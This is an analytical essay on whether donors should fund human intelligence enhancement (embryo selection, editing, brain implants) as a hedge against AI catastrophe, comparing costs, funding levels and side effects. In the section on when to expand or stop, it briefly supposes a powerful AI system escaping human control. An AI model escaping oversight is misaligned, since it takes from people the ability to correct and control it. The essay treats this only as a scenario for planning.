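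A donor loses little by waiting if they expect a clear answer within two years, but would give up 1.5 percentage points if they expect it to take 20. The waste grows a little faster than the benefit as the wait gets longer, so the price of a percentage point rises from about $340 million in the top row to $475 million in the bottom one. The date of the answer therefore affects how much is at stake more than whether enhancement is good value.

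It may never be clear whether an AI system's alignment work is sound. Researchers might disagree about it for years, so a donor who plans to start only once failure is certain could wait far longer than ten years.

The example also favors enhancement because it uses a 4% hazard rate instead of the 7% used in the middle case in the earlier sections. At 7%, starting now lowers the risk by about 0.5 points instead of 0.9, and each point costs about $660 million.

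### Paying in steps

A donor can reduce the waste further by funding the programme in stages and keeping the right to stop after each one. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) develops a theory of projects whose funder can review progress at any time using the latest information. According to Pindyck's summary of the result, funding the early stages can be worthwhile even when the project as a whole looks like a loss, provided the funder can stop partway and the early work reduces both the expected cost of finishing and the uncertainty about that cost. Weitzman and two colleagues used the theory to evaluate demonstration plants for synthetic fuel, and found that learning about costs could justify building them.

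The same reasoning applies to the worked example. Suppose that the 30% chance of success is the product of a 50% chance that the method works and a 60% chance that, if it does, the people it produces prevent catastrophe. Suppose also, rather optimistically, that five years of research will show whether the method works. A donor who stops after five years if it doesn't will spend an expected $375 million in the first decade instead of $500 million. Risk still falls by 0.9 points, because the donor stops only if continuing would achieve nothing.

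Research projects can rarely stop and restart as easily as the nuclear power stations in Pindyck's calculation, which assumed that companies could halt construction at no cost and resume it later. A research team that loses its grant will find other jobs, and a laboratory can't suspend the care of a monkey colony. A donor who keeps stopping and restarting might end up with less research than one who gave a smaller amount steadily.

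The scientists will also know more about their progress than the donor does, and they have an interest in continuing. Pindyck cites work by Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, who found that when funders and managers have different interests and information, too many projects get abandoned, rather than too many bad ones surviving. A donor could guard against both mistakes by agreeing on the tests in advance and paying outside biologists to judge the results.

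A sensible first stage would therefore be small and would fund work on questions whose answers could change the donor's mind. Pindyck mentions a cheaper version of this for construction projects, where a company can pay for an engineering study first and build only if the study suggests that costs will be low. For enhancement, this might mean checking the genetic scores independently or having stem cell biologists review Benson-Tilsen's technical roadmaps. Benson-Tilsen has offered to pay for a critical assessment by an expert of the reader's choosing.

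### Three arguments for waiting

A commenter on *New cause area* suggested making a safe, aligned AI first and then using it to develop enhancement, which it could do much faster and more safely than people. If this works, decades of research on enhancement by people will have saved very little time. This possibility is the best argument against treating enhancement as urgent for its own sake or for its medical benefits.

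This is a weaker argument against the hedge, because the worked example already counts all early spending as wasted if AI-assisted alignment succeeds. In the remaining 30% of futures, nobody has an aligned AI to ask. The commenter seems to accept this, and describes enhancement as a secondary strategy that might deserve some money for diversification.

The argument for waiting is stronger if people can use AI for biology even when they can't trust it with alignment. Suppose AI shortened a programme that began in year 10 from 30 years to 25. The programme would finish in year 35, only five years after one that began today. The benefit of starting now would fall from 0.9 points to 0.5, while the expected waste would stay at $350 million. This somewhat understates the benefit, because a programme that began today could also use the AI once it arrived.

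Another reason to wait is that more money may be coming. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger thezvi expects a lot of new philanthropic money from people who can sell their shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Lightcone Commons is a new platform where donors can coordinate their grants, and its organisers expect its first round to give away about $20 million. A few million dollars today may seem unimportant if much richer donors are about to arrive.

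But those donors won't be able to make up for the years lost before they arrived. Because more money may come later, today's donors have good reason to leave the expensive stages to others and fund the slow work that will make those stages possible. A donor who waits can also invest the money. At 5% a year above inflation, $50 million would become about $81 million in ten years. That is a good return if the project will be just as useful then, but in the worked example, a third of the futures in which AI-assisted alignment fails have already ended in catastrophe by year 10.

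There may also be too few people to judge the applications. Thezvi, who has taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and will be an evaluator at Lightcone Commons, says the fund's latest round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. He spent more than the expected 30 hours on it and still felt short of time. He also warns that new donors often take a long time to give away much of their money. This matters for donors who plan to fund enhancement later, because waiting has no benefit if they never give.

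The remaining argument for waiting is that research will become cheaper. DNA sequencing, gene editing and laboratory automation are all likely to improve, and Pindyck found that this kind of outside change in costs favours waiting. Suppose the first decade of work costs $500 million today but would cost $300 million if it began in ten years. A donor who waits saves the extra $200 million only if AI-assisted alignment fails and the work goes ahead. At a 30% chance of that, the saving forgone adds $60 million to the expected cost of starting now, raising it from $350 million to $410 million. This weakens the case for starting now but does not overturn it.

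Not everything will get cheaper at the same rate. A donor could reasonably postpone sequencing large numbers of genomes, since the price may fall, but has less reason to postpone a study that has to follow animals for five years.

### When to expand and when to stop

News that AI-assisted alignment is failing would seem to justify spending more. If the chance of failure in the worked example rose from 30% to 50% and nothing else changed, starting now would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, and the cost per point would fall from about $400 million to $170 million. If the chance of failure instead fell to 10%, the cost per point would rise to about $1.5 billion.

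But the same news might mean that catastrophe is closer. If the chance of failure rose to 50% and the hazard rate rose to 15% a year, starting now would lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. So if a powerful AI system escaped and governments showed no sign of responding, that would be a reason to spend less on enhancement and more on whatever could help immediately.

A credible long pause is the clearest signal to expand. Suppose a treaty lowered the hazard rate to 2% a year but banned the systems that would have done the alignment research, raising the chance of AI assistance failing or being unavailable to 90%. A ten-year head start would then lower the risk by about 2.7 percentage points, and the expected waste would be only $50 million. A donor with a small programme already running could expand it within months, while one who had waited would first have to find scientists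 and laboratories.

Spending should fall if AI systems solve alignment problems that have no score for measuring progress, and if independent researchers can check the solutions and find that they still work on more capable models. That would be much stronger evidence for AI-assisted alignment than Anthropic's experiment was. A first review would make sense at the end of 2028, some months after OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher.

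A donor should also be ready to spend more if macaques born from laboratory-made eggs grow up healthy and have healthy young, or if a new genetic score predicts differences between siblings much better than today's scores. Serious, unexplained defects in several groups of monkeys would be a reason to stop. So would a lasting ban in every country with the necessary laboratories, although a donor might keep paying for animal research if the ban seemed likely to end. If a company starts funding a step because it expects a profit, the donor should move the money to a step that nobody is funding.

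A donor is less free to stop once children are born. The donor can end a research grant, but somebody will have to follow those children's health for decades, whatever happens with AI. A donor who helps bring about the first births should set aside money for this beforehand.

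## What is spent on enhancement and on AI safety

Donors are putting a few million dollars into human intelligence enhancement as a hedge against AI risk in 2026, and almost all of the traceable money comes from Jaan Tallinn. Funders who publish their figures give at least ten times as much to AI safety. Companies have raised far larger sums for brain implants and embryo technology, but mainly to treat paralysis, infertility and inherited disease. Some of the work needed for a hedge has no paying customers.

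### Three kinds of money

The table separates philanthropy aimed at enhancement from private investment in related technology and from research that enhancement could draw on. Adding the three together would overstate spending on enhancement. For example, an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor may be well worth what its investors paid, yet do very little to bring forward the first strongly enhanced scientist.

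| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philanthropy aimed at enhancement** | | | |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's enhancement round | $2–4 million planned | 2026 | Research on self-enhancement, especially of intelligence |
| Berkeley Genomics Project | $79,517 in its founder's Manifund account | Mid-2026 | Promoting germline enhancement |
| **Private money with other aims** | | | |
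| Neuralink | $650 million | June 2025 | Brain implants, first for paralysed patients |
| Merge Labs | About $250 million | January 2026 | Linking brains with AI to raise human abilities |
| Preventive | About $30 million, reportedly | 2025 | Editing embryos to prevent inherited disease |
| Nucleus | $3.5 million in its first round | Early 2020s | Scoring embryos for disease, IQ and other traits |
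| **Research that enhancement could draw on** | | | |
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion | Finished in 2003 | Reading the first human genome |
| Biological data for AI | $1.8 billion, partly private | October 2026 | Training AI models of biology |

The amounts also measure different things. Tallinn's is a planned amount, the Berkeley Genomics Project's is the balance of one account, and the companies' are sums that investors expect to last several years.

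### What donors give to enhancement

Tallinn's round is about a tenth of the $20–40 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to distribute in 2026. The fund is running separate rounds on climate change and animal welfare with the same budget, so the amount looks more like a standard allotment than a judgement about how much funding enhancement deserves. The fund expects to announce the results by the end of November 2026.

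The enhancement round could well give more than planned. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later results, eight of its twelve rounds between 2019 and 2025 exceeded the top of their estimated range, and none fell below the bottom. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million, against an estimate of $10–20 million. If the enhancement round overshot by the same proportion, it would give about $7 million. The fund's 2024 round for flexHEGs, devices built into AI chips that could enforce limits on their use, is a closer precedent because it was also a specialised round on an unfamiliar technical subject. It gave $4.1 million against an estimate of $1–4 million.

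Some of the money may not go to making people cleverer. The organisers' examples of self-enhancement include eyeglasses and antibiotics, and they also invite philosophical work on how people should use such technologies. Both companies and charities can apply, and the fund may buy a stake in a company instead of making a grant. Benson-Tilsen, who will help choose the winners, is mostly interested in methods that could produce geniuses, but he doesn't have the final say.

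Benson-Tilsen's own organisation, the Berkeley Genomics Project, is tiny. He founded it in late 2024, according to Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026). He then asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, in *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. Asked what other money he had raised, he answered "$0 from nowhere" and said he was living on his savings. An early record of his Manifund account lists 16 donations totalling $17,865, the largest being $7,000. By mid-2026 the account held $79,517. That isn't the project's whole income, because he had already withdrawn some money, and the project also accepts gifts through another organisation, Hack Club, that don't appear on its Manifund page.

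More money for enhancement could come from the grant platform Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that its evaluators can recommend any organisation, whether or not it has applied, and that the platform also collects applications from Manifund. An enhancement project could therefore get money there without a special round, but it would have to persuade an evaluator that it is a better use of the money than the AI safety projects it competes with.

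### What companies are paying for

The largest sums go to brain implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, announced in June 2025 that it had raised $650 million. Its first users are people with paralysis, though Musk has long said he wants implants to help people keep up with AI. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. Merge Labs is more open than Neuralink about aiming at enhancement.

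Germline companies have raised less, and those that edit embryos are small and unstable. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three start-ups, Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. Preventive and Origin both present their work as a way to prevent disease.

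Nucleus markets embryo selection for intelligence more directly. It advertises on the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby", and for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF, it scores embryos for IQ and hundreds of health conditions. Its first funding round, led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, raised $3.5 million. Companies that make eggs and sperm from stem cells, such as Conception, aim to treat infertility, but they matter more to the hedge than Nucleus because repeated selection depends on their technique.

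Mother Jones also cites a much larger figure from the market research firm Astute Analytica, $36.5 billion of capital flowing into genetic optimisation in 2024. This is hard to believe as a measure of investment in start-ups that want to improve babies, because it is more than 1,200 times Preventive's funding. Astute Analytica probably counted a far wider industry, perhaps including ordinary fertility treatment or genetic testing.

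Much of this money comes from the same few people. Thiel, Altman and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have all backed genetic start-ups, and all are heavily invested in AI. Mother Jones attributes their interest in enhancement largely to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They may also simply expect to make a profit, so their investments don't show that they see enhancement as a hedge. Musk says he stayed out of genetics because of what he called "the Hitler problem". Fear of association with eugenics may be one reason implants attract so much more money than work on embryos does.

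### Research that enhancement can borrow

Germline enhancement depends on research that taxpayers funded for other reasons. Sequencing the first human genome took 13 years and $3 billion. By 2019 a laboratory could sequence one for about $1,000, and *The Age of Programmable Biology* (Diamandis 2026) puts the price at roughly $200 now. Without that fall in price, nobody could afford to sequence the millions of people whose DNA makes a genetic score possible, or to offer embryo sequencing to consumers.

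Diamandis also reports that the US National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and four private partners, including Google DeepMind and Meta, have committed a combined $1.8 billion to producing biological data for AI. The same article announces his own biology investment fund, so he has an interest in making the field sound active. No part of the programme is for raising intelligence, but the data would speed up both germline and adult research if they let AI predict what a genetic change will do inside a cell.

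The US government does not fund the research that matters most for human enhancement. Since 1996, a clause in the annual federal budget has barred researchers from using federal funds to create human embryos for research or to destroy them. An American laboratory that wants to fertilise an artificial egg and study the resulting embryo therefore needs private money.

### What AI safety receives

No single total for AI safety spending is reliable, because each funder counts something different. The biggest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It had directed a cumulative $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Spread over ten years, that would be about $34 million a year, and over five years about $67 million.

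Governments have also begun to fund this work. The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, or roughly $36 million. The project has made its first 60 grants. The £27 million figure is unusually easy to interpret because it covers only alignment research, but it includes contributions from partners, so adding it to the partners' totals would count some money twice.

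Some narrow topics get more than enhancement does. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Together with the British fund, that is about $46 million, or 11 to 23 times the planned enhancement round. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, runs an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists studies of whether AI helps people attack computer systems, among other projects. Much of this work is testing, which helps spot danger but doesn't by itself make a system safe.

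Some funding related to AI goes to neither AI safety nor human enhancement. For example, ten American foundations are offering $10 million in Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* for communities that want a say in how AI affects education, work and the arts. Counting every grant about AI as AI safety would greatly overstate how much donors spend on preventing catastrophe.

The largest part of AI safety spending may be what AI developers spend on their own safety teams. Developers seldom publish separate safety budgets, and it isn't obvious what should count. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better product. The computing power for a safety experiment might also cost more than the people who run it. The comparison above leaves developers out, so it understates AI safety spending, perhaps by a great deal.

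Forethought, a small research group, studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million to $5.1 million, which pays for 13 to 16 staff. Tallinn's planned enhancement round is at most $4 million, slightly less than the lower of those budgets.

### The third person and the 3,000th

Benson-Tilsen asks whether it is better to be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third in enhancement. The question relies on the idea that the first people in a field take the best projects, so each person who joins later adds less.

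A simple way to quantify this is to assume that every doubling of a field's workforce does the same amount of good. The benefit of adding the nth person is then proportional to ln(n/(n − 1)), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is very close to 1/n for all but the smallest fields. The next table illustrates this under the assumption that a doubling does as much good in enhancement as in AI safety. Only the definition of who already works on enhancement varies.

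| Who counts as working on enhancement | The newcomer is the | Effect, compared with the 3,000th person in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Only people whose stated aim is to speed it up | 3rd | About 1,200 times as large |
| Everyone at a typical conference on the subject | 100th | 30 times as large |
| All biologists whose results it needs (an assumed number) | 2,000th | 1.5 times as large |

The middle row has some basis in fact. Truthdig describes a three-day meeting held by the Berkeley Genomics Project in June 2025, where around 100 people discussed embryo selection and editing. Many were investors, company founders or prospective parents rather than full-time researchers, but they cared about the field's progress. "Third" is a fair count only if it is limited to people who work on almost nothing else and do so for this reason.

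Doubling the work is also unlikely to be worth the same in both fields. Suppose that doubling AI safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Suppose also that doubling enhancement work would give a five-year head start, which is worth at most about 0.4 points in the middle case. Every figure in the last column then falls by a factor of ten. The third person in enhancement still has 120 times the effect of the 3,000th person in AI safety. The hundredth has three times the effect of that 3,000th person, but the 2,000th has less than a sixth.

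The assumption about doublings also fails for very small fields. Going from two people to four can't plausibly bring enhancement forward by five years. Two people without a laboratory can write roadmaps, organise meetings and look for money, but they can't mature a human egg. A field that needs expensive equipment may gain little from its first few members, then a lot once it has enough people and money for a working laboratory. So the factor of 1,200 is certainly too high, and the factor of 30 may be too.

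AI safety still seems to have good uses for more money, and the 3,000th person in the field may still be very useful. thezvi writes that the opportunities in this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund were much better than before, and that he would gladly have seen his choices get vastly more money than the round had. He is an insider judging his own field, but the AI Safety Fund also had more than 100 competitive proposals for its latest grants.

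Few people independently test embryo scores, and a new researcher might be roughly the third. A donor could pay someone to spend a year checking whether companies' scores predict any differences between siblings.

### What companies will leave undone

A donor gains nothing by paying for something that customers would have paid for anyway. Embryo scoring is the clearest case, because its sellers have willing customers and don't need charity. Patients already screen their embryos for extra chromosomes and simple genetic disorders in 44% of American IVF cycles, and a company that also predicts IQ can sell to them. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families already buy a possible genetic advantage for their children.

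But their customers have no good way to tell whether the product works. Choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 2.5 IQ points, as calculated earlier, while siblings often differ by ten or more. A family could never detect the effect in its own child, and would have to wait years even to try. Nucleus has published simulations in which its screening lowers the risk of several common diseases by 27–67%, but nobody has peer-reviewed them. These companies have little to gain from a strict test that might disappoint their customers, so donors are the natural funders of independent testing.

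Spending on infertility treatment could fund the hardest step on the germline route, which is making a healthy egg or sperm from a stem cell. But a couple who only want a healthy baby have no reason to accept several rounds of selection, which would keep the cells in culture longer and give them more chances to be damaged. Donors would therefore have to fund the work that turns a fertility treatment into repeated selection, such as ways to sort and transfer single chromosomes and to check that cells stay healthy from one round to the next.

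In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, Benson-Tilsen suggests finding fields that already have plenty of people and are making good progress, then funding the neglected work that, combined with theirs, would reach the goal. This is cheaper than building a whole science, but it leaves the donor dependent on the companies in those fields. If the companies developing artificial eggs stall, for example, the work on repeated selection can't be used.

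Gene editing is harder to predict. Companies that correct one mutation at a time don't need to make hundreds of safe edits. But common illnesses such as heart disease depend on many genes, as intelligence does, so a medical market for large-scale editing may eventually develop. A donor who funds it now might make it available a few years sooner, or might only pay for work that an investor would have funded later.

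The medical market should deliver safer surgery and more durable electrodes for brain implants. Benson-Tilsen thinks Neuralink is growing sensibly as a business, but he can't see how it will reach the far larger number of connections that strong enhancement would probably need. He would like someone to work out where the research has gaps and whether a lack of money causes them. He also says that none of the work that he knows of on returning brain cells to a younger state is ambitious enough. Nobody sells a test that can distinguish a real rise in intelligence from the effect of practice at taking tests, and any adult programme would need one.

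Private investors are also likely to wait until the technique is nearly ready, because a typical venture fund has to return its money in about ten years and the middle germline timeline has 15 years of research and testing before the first birth. That leaves the early research and the slow animal studies to donors and public agencies. The further 20 years that an enhanced child takes to grow up need not deter investors, because parents would pay at conception.

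### What more money would add

Extra money would at first bring very basic gains. Forethought's budget is about $320,000 a year per staff member. At that rate, the balance in Benson-Tilsen's account would pay for one person for three months, and Tallinn's planned round would pay for 6 to 13 people for a year. Laboratory work usually costs more per person because of equipment and materials.

In the earlier worked example, a small programme spent $10 million a year and brought forward the arrival of enhanced people by five years. That comes to $100 million over ten years, and the planned round is equal to 2–4% of that. If the time saved rose in proportion to the money, the round would save between five and ten weeks. In the middle case, that would lower the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.006 to 0.012 percentage points, or about $330 million per point. These figures depend on all the guesses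 in the example, and the first few million could achieve more per dollar than average if they went to cheap work that nobody else would pay for.

The cheap first stage suggested earlier, score tests and roadmap reviews, would need few people, so a round of this size could probably pay for it. The next stage, work on repeated selection, would need laboratories. Following monkeys born from artificial eggs would probably cost the most, and it makes sense only once there is a technique worth testing.

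A much larger sum might be hard to spend well at first. Benson-Tilsen has warned applicants that his bar will be high. His ideal proposal would explain how a technology works, map the route to it, identify the main obstacles and tackle one of them, though he admits that this is unrealistic. The fund also won't give money to individual researchers unless an established organisation takes responsibility for it. Because the grant round is new, few scientists can have planned their careers around it, so a promise to repeat it for several years might attract better proposals than doubling it once. If the recommenders give less than the $2 million Tallinn is willing to spend, the most likely reason will be a shortage of good projects.

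Smaller donors may be able to increase their effect through the fund's matching pledges. Under a two-to-one pledge, Tallinn gives a project $200,000 when another donor gives it $100,000, up to a limit. But if nobody claims the $200,000, he will presumably give it to another good cause, so the match adds only the difference in value between the two causes.

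## Side effects that change the expected value

In the middle case, a five-year head start lowers the risk of catastrophe by at most about 0.4 percentage points, so a small harm could cancel the benefit. Enhanced people might speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research. Public anger about enhancement could also drive some staff and donors away from AI safety, and losing about 7% of AI safety work would cancel the gain.

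### More people to build dangerous AI

Benson-Tilsen supports human intelligence enhancement, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he sets out the case against it. He doesn't believe all the arguments, though he says some give him real pause. He assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, because offering it only to people of good character would be impractical and probably wrong. Some enhanced people would therefore go to work on AI.

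He divides AI research into two kinds, which he calls Red and Blue. Red research scales up methods that already work, using huge data centres and a great deal of money. Blue research looks for new ideas, and people can do it on ordinary computers. Enhancement would speed up Blue research more directly, because a lack of difficult ideas is holding it back. This worries him because Blue research is hard to regulate and, in his view, does the most to bring AGI closer in the long run. Red research would gain less from cleverness alone, but its salaries and prestige would attract enhanced people as they attract clever people today.

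Regulators would probably gain less than either. Officials need time to understand the danger and negotiate with one another, and most of them would be unenhanced. Even a modest difference in speed could matter if researchers got too far ahead for regulators to keep up, as has happened with media piracy.

The most troubling possibility is that intelligence enhancement may help capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can test many ideas at once, see which ones work and combine them. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments, because most of the important problems will appear only in AGI itself. They often make progress by learning that an approach cannot work, and each newcomer has to absorb those lessons before adding to them. Alignment work may also depend on patience and a willingness to doubt one's own ideas, which do not necessarily rise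 with IQ.

If this is right, alignment needs extraordinary people, while AI companies can also use many fairly clever ones. Mild enhancement would then be worse for safety than strong enhancement. An average gain of 2.5 IQ points from embryo selection would produce very few people able to solve alignment, but it would slightly enlarge the pool AI companies recruit from. A donor has little reason to expand today's embryo selection for AI safety.

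### Cleverer but not wiser

Enhanced people might also have different values from everyone else. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology could be unusually overconfident or hostile to regulation, and might press their children to serve a cause. Society would have little experience of teaching ethics to such children, or of noticing when they were mistaken or lying. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they could all make the same mistake about AI, and other people might trust them because of their intelligence.

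He compares the general danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Biologists can select for intelligence because psychologists can measure it, but nobody has a comparable test for wisdom.

One reader of the essay thought there was already evidence of this problem. The reader estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with judging what matters most. Later estimates in the discussion put the number of people with such an IQ between one million and 7.5 million, which doesn't change the point much.

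This is weak evidence about whether such people would be good at alignment, since most have never tried it. It is better evidence that enhanced people would not automatically choose to work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking about the question. He expected to keep seeing enhancement as valuable, but also saw great value in good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture for enhanced children.

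A commenter on *New cause area* proposed offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. The commenter admitted that somebody would have to define moral improvement. That would give whoever ran the programme a worrying amount of power over other people's characters.

### Fewer reasons to build it

Benson-Tilsen's replies are mostly in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The first is that intelligence enhancement could weaken the motive for building AGI. Supporters of AGI promise cures for disease, longer lives and cheap energy. If millions of very gifted people were already supplying these things, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and its developers would find it harder to justify the risk in public.

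He also expects a richer society to make better decisions. People with fewer urgent problems can care more about the distant future, and governments with more spare capacity can monitor research and negotiate treaties. If enhancement is widely available, it should also strengthen the majority who want to restrain a reckless minority. Smarter leaders of AI companies might see the danger. If not, they would still find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were clearly smarter and better informed.

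The evidence on motives is discouraging. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and links between brains and machines were all going to happen, according to Mother Jones. He has since invested in all three, so he does not seem to regard enhancement as a substitute for AI. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people are trying to build AGI because they think they can, regardless of how many human geniuses there are. Benson-Tilsen himself writes in the *FAQ* that the effect is "presumably not very large", since many developers want money, power or status.

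He has a better answer when the question is whether to ban AGI worldwide. A company can excuse its own research by saying that a rival would do it anyway, but that excuse doesn't work against a ban that binds everyone. Opponents of a ban would have to argue that the world needs AGI's benefits, and supporters could then offer enhancement as an alternative.

Benson-Tilsen's broadest argument is a reversal test, a method that Bostrom helped develop. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so raising it should probably help. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* contains a good reply to this argument. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, and a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them, so today's level might be safer than it looks.

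### When the effects begin

Much of the harm, like most of the benefit, requires enhanced people to be working before AGI arrives, when they could still help build it or make it safe. In the middle case, that happens in only about 12% of futures, even with a five-year head start.

Other effects could begin as soon as people expect enhancement to succeed. AI companies might hurry to finish building AGI before enhanced people could replace or regulate them. A government that saw a rival enhancing its citizens might push harder for AGI. A bitter public quarrel over enhancement could distract politicians from AI. The motive to build AGI would also start to weaken early. All these effects seem likely to remain tiny while enhancement receives a few million dollars a year.

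This side effect could do the most damage during a long pause, which is also when enhancement would be most useful. A treaty could stop most Red research but much less Blue research. Enhanced people might then speed up Blue research until somebody found a way to build AGI on modest hardware.

### Eugenics and parental choice

The history of eugenics gives people good reason to distrust attempts to improve the next generation. American authorities forcibly sterilised people with mental disabilities, and Nazi Germany used ideas about heredity to justify mass murder. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Its members have argued repeatedly about genetic enhancement.

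The argument resumed in March 2026, when Benson-Tilsen published *New cause area* on the movement's forum. One critic replied with a list of earlier threads and said that reopening the subject was harmful. The critic argued that it undermined the movement's work in poorer countries, damaged its credibility in global health, and drove away people from groups that had suffered oppression or genocide in the name of eugenics. The critic doubted that anyone in the movement could discuss the subject without causing these harms.

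Benson-Tilsen said he understood why the earlier threads had provoked this reaction, and offered to talk to anyone put off by the subject. He defines eugenics as the belief that some traits are good and others bad for everyone, as judged by people in power. He wants parents to make their own choices, and opposes paying particular kinds of people to have or not have children. He says he is interested in differences between individuals, not between racial groups.

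This moral distinction is important, but it does not fully answer the critic, who was worried about the effects of the association. Benson-Tilsen conceded that newcomers might not be able to tell whether the movement was supporting eugenics. The association is hard to avoid even at his own meetings. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that, according to several participants, a pseudonymous blogger known for promoting race science attended the Berkeley Genomics Project's 2025 meeting. Benson-Tilsen could neither confirm nor deny the blogger's attendance.

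A second critic objected that Benson-Tilsen would not control the technology once it existed. People have often mistreated groups they considered inferior, and might do so again if one country adopted enhancement and its neighbour banned it. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, especially if the technology were cheap and widely available. He would also like a liberal democracy to develop it first. That might set a good example, but it would not stop a dictatorship from copying the methods.

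Parents can also face pressure without any government involvement. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, gave Undark the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and might feel a duty to accept if a clinic offered to change their future child's skin colour. Benson-Tilsen calls such pressure "soft eugenics" and wants to combat it, though he doubts it would outweigh the benefits.

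The hedge conflicts more with parental choice than an ordinary fertility service does, because a donor who wants more geniuses to protect humanity hopes parents will choose intelligence. Benson-Tilsen recognises this danger and wants a "motivational firewall" between his concern about AI and his practical work. A donor could respect that firewall by never paying or pressing parents to choose intelligence, while being open about the motive for the grant.

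### Children, access and the law

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, asks how safe and fair an enhancement is and whether it involves coercion, according to Stanford Magazine. Embryo editing does badly on safety. Editing may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. It could implant an embryo with errors that the test missed, and the child might pass them on. American and British academies wrote in 2020 that they found it hard to imagine a test that would solve this problem. More precise editing tools have since reduced some kinds of error, but every cell would still need to be checked.

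The medical case for accepting these risks is narrow, because most couples who carry a single-gene disease can select a healthy embryo instead of editing one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 such diseases, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year might need editing. If the hedge proves unnecessary, research on editing single genes will have little medical benefit. Lowering the risk of common diseases could help many more families, but it would usually require many edits.

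Selection avoids editing errors but could still have unwanted effects. A reader of *New cause area* worried that choosing genes for intelligence would produce less sociable or less happy people. Benson-Tilsen replied that IQ has a slight positive correlation with autism but mostly negative correlations with other psychiatric conditions. These correlations are reassuring about gains within the ordinary range of IQ, but much less so about a child far outside that range.

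Access is already unequal. Genetic Literacy Project's *Genius children* (2025) reports that some parents in Silicon Valley pay up to $50,000 for services that include screening embryos for IQ. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that critics accused Nucleus's cheaper service of treating children as goods. In Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos*, Greely describes the fear that rich families could create a genetic caste and leave everyone else behind.

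Benson-Tilsen expects laboratory-made eggs to make the technology much cheaper in the long run. But even a free service could work much better for some groups than for others, because genetic scores need data from people of similar ancestry to the parents. Donors could reduce this inequality by paying for better data on the groups for whom today's scores work poorly.

The United States, Australia, the European Union and Britain prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. The American ban depends partly on a clause that Congress adds to spending bills every year, so it could end quickly. Michigan Public (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the rules. Private contracts can also limit research. The Broad Institute, which licenses important gene-editing tools, says its written licences prohibit changes to the human germline.

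Some companies have considered working in countries with looser laws. This might save time, but it could also lead to the kind of mistake that Lovell-Badge fears would set back the whole field.

### How much harm would cancel the benefit

Suppose that enhancement helps with probability p and then lowers the risk of catastrophe by g. Suppose also that it does harm with probability r and then raises the risk by h. The net value is:

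pg − rh

In the middle case, a five-year head start raises the chance of having enough time by four percentage points, and 40% of those extra futures are hedge worlds, so p is 1.6%. Enhanced people have a 25% chance of making the difference, so g is 25 percentage points. Multiplying p by g gives the benefit stated earlier of 0.4 points, or about 0.1 if alignment takes enhanced people a long time.

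The table shows how large each harm would have to be to bring the net value to zero. The calculation is illustrative.

| Harm | Probability (r) | Harm (h) that cancels 0.4 points | Harm (h) that cancels 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people speed up AI or misuse their abilities | 12%, the chance that they arrive before AGI | 3.3 points | 0.8 points |
| AI companies hurry because they expect enhancement | 10%, assumed | 4 points | 1 point |
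| An effect that occurs in every future | 100% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

To judge the first row, suppose enhanced people double the speed of AI research. If they arrive five years sooner, they bring AGI forward by up to two and a half years, and by about two on average. Their alignment work still starts five years sooner, so they gain time overall, but everyone else working on safety loses about two years.

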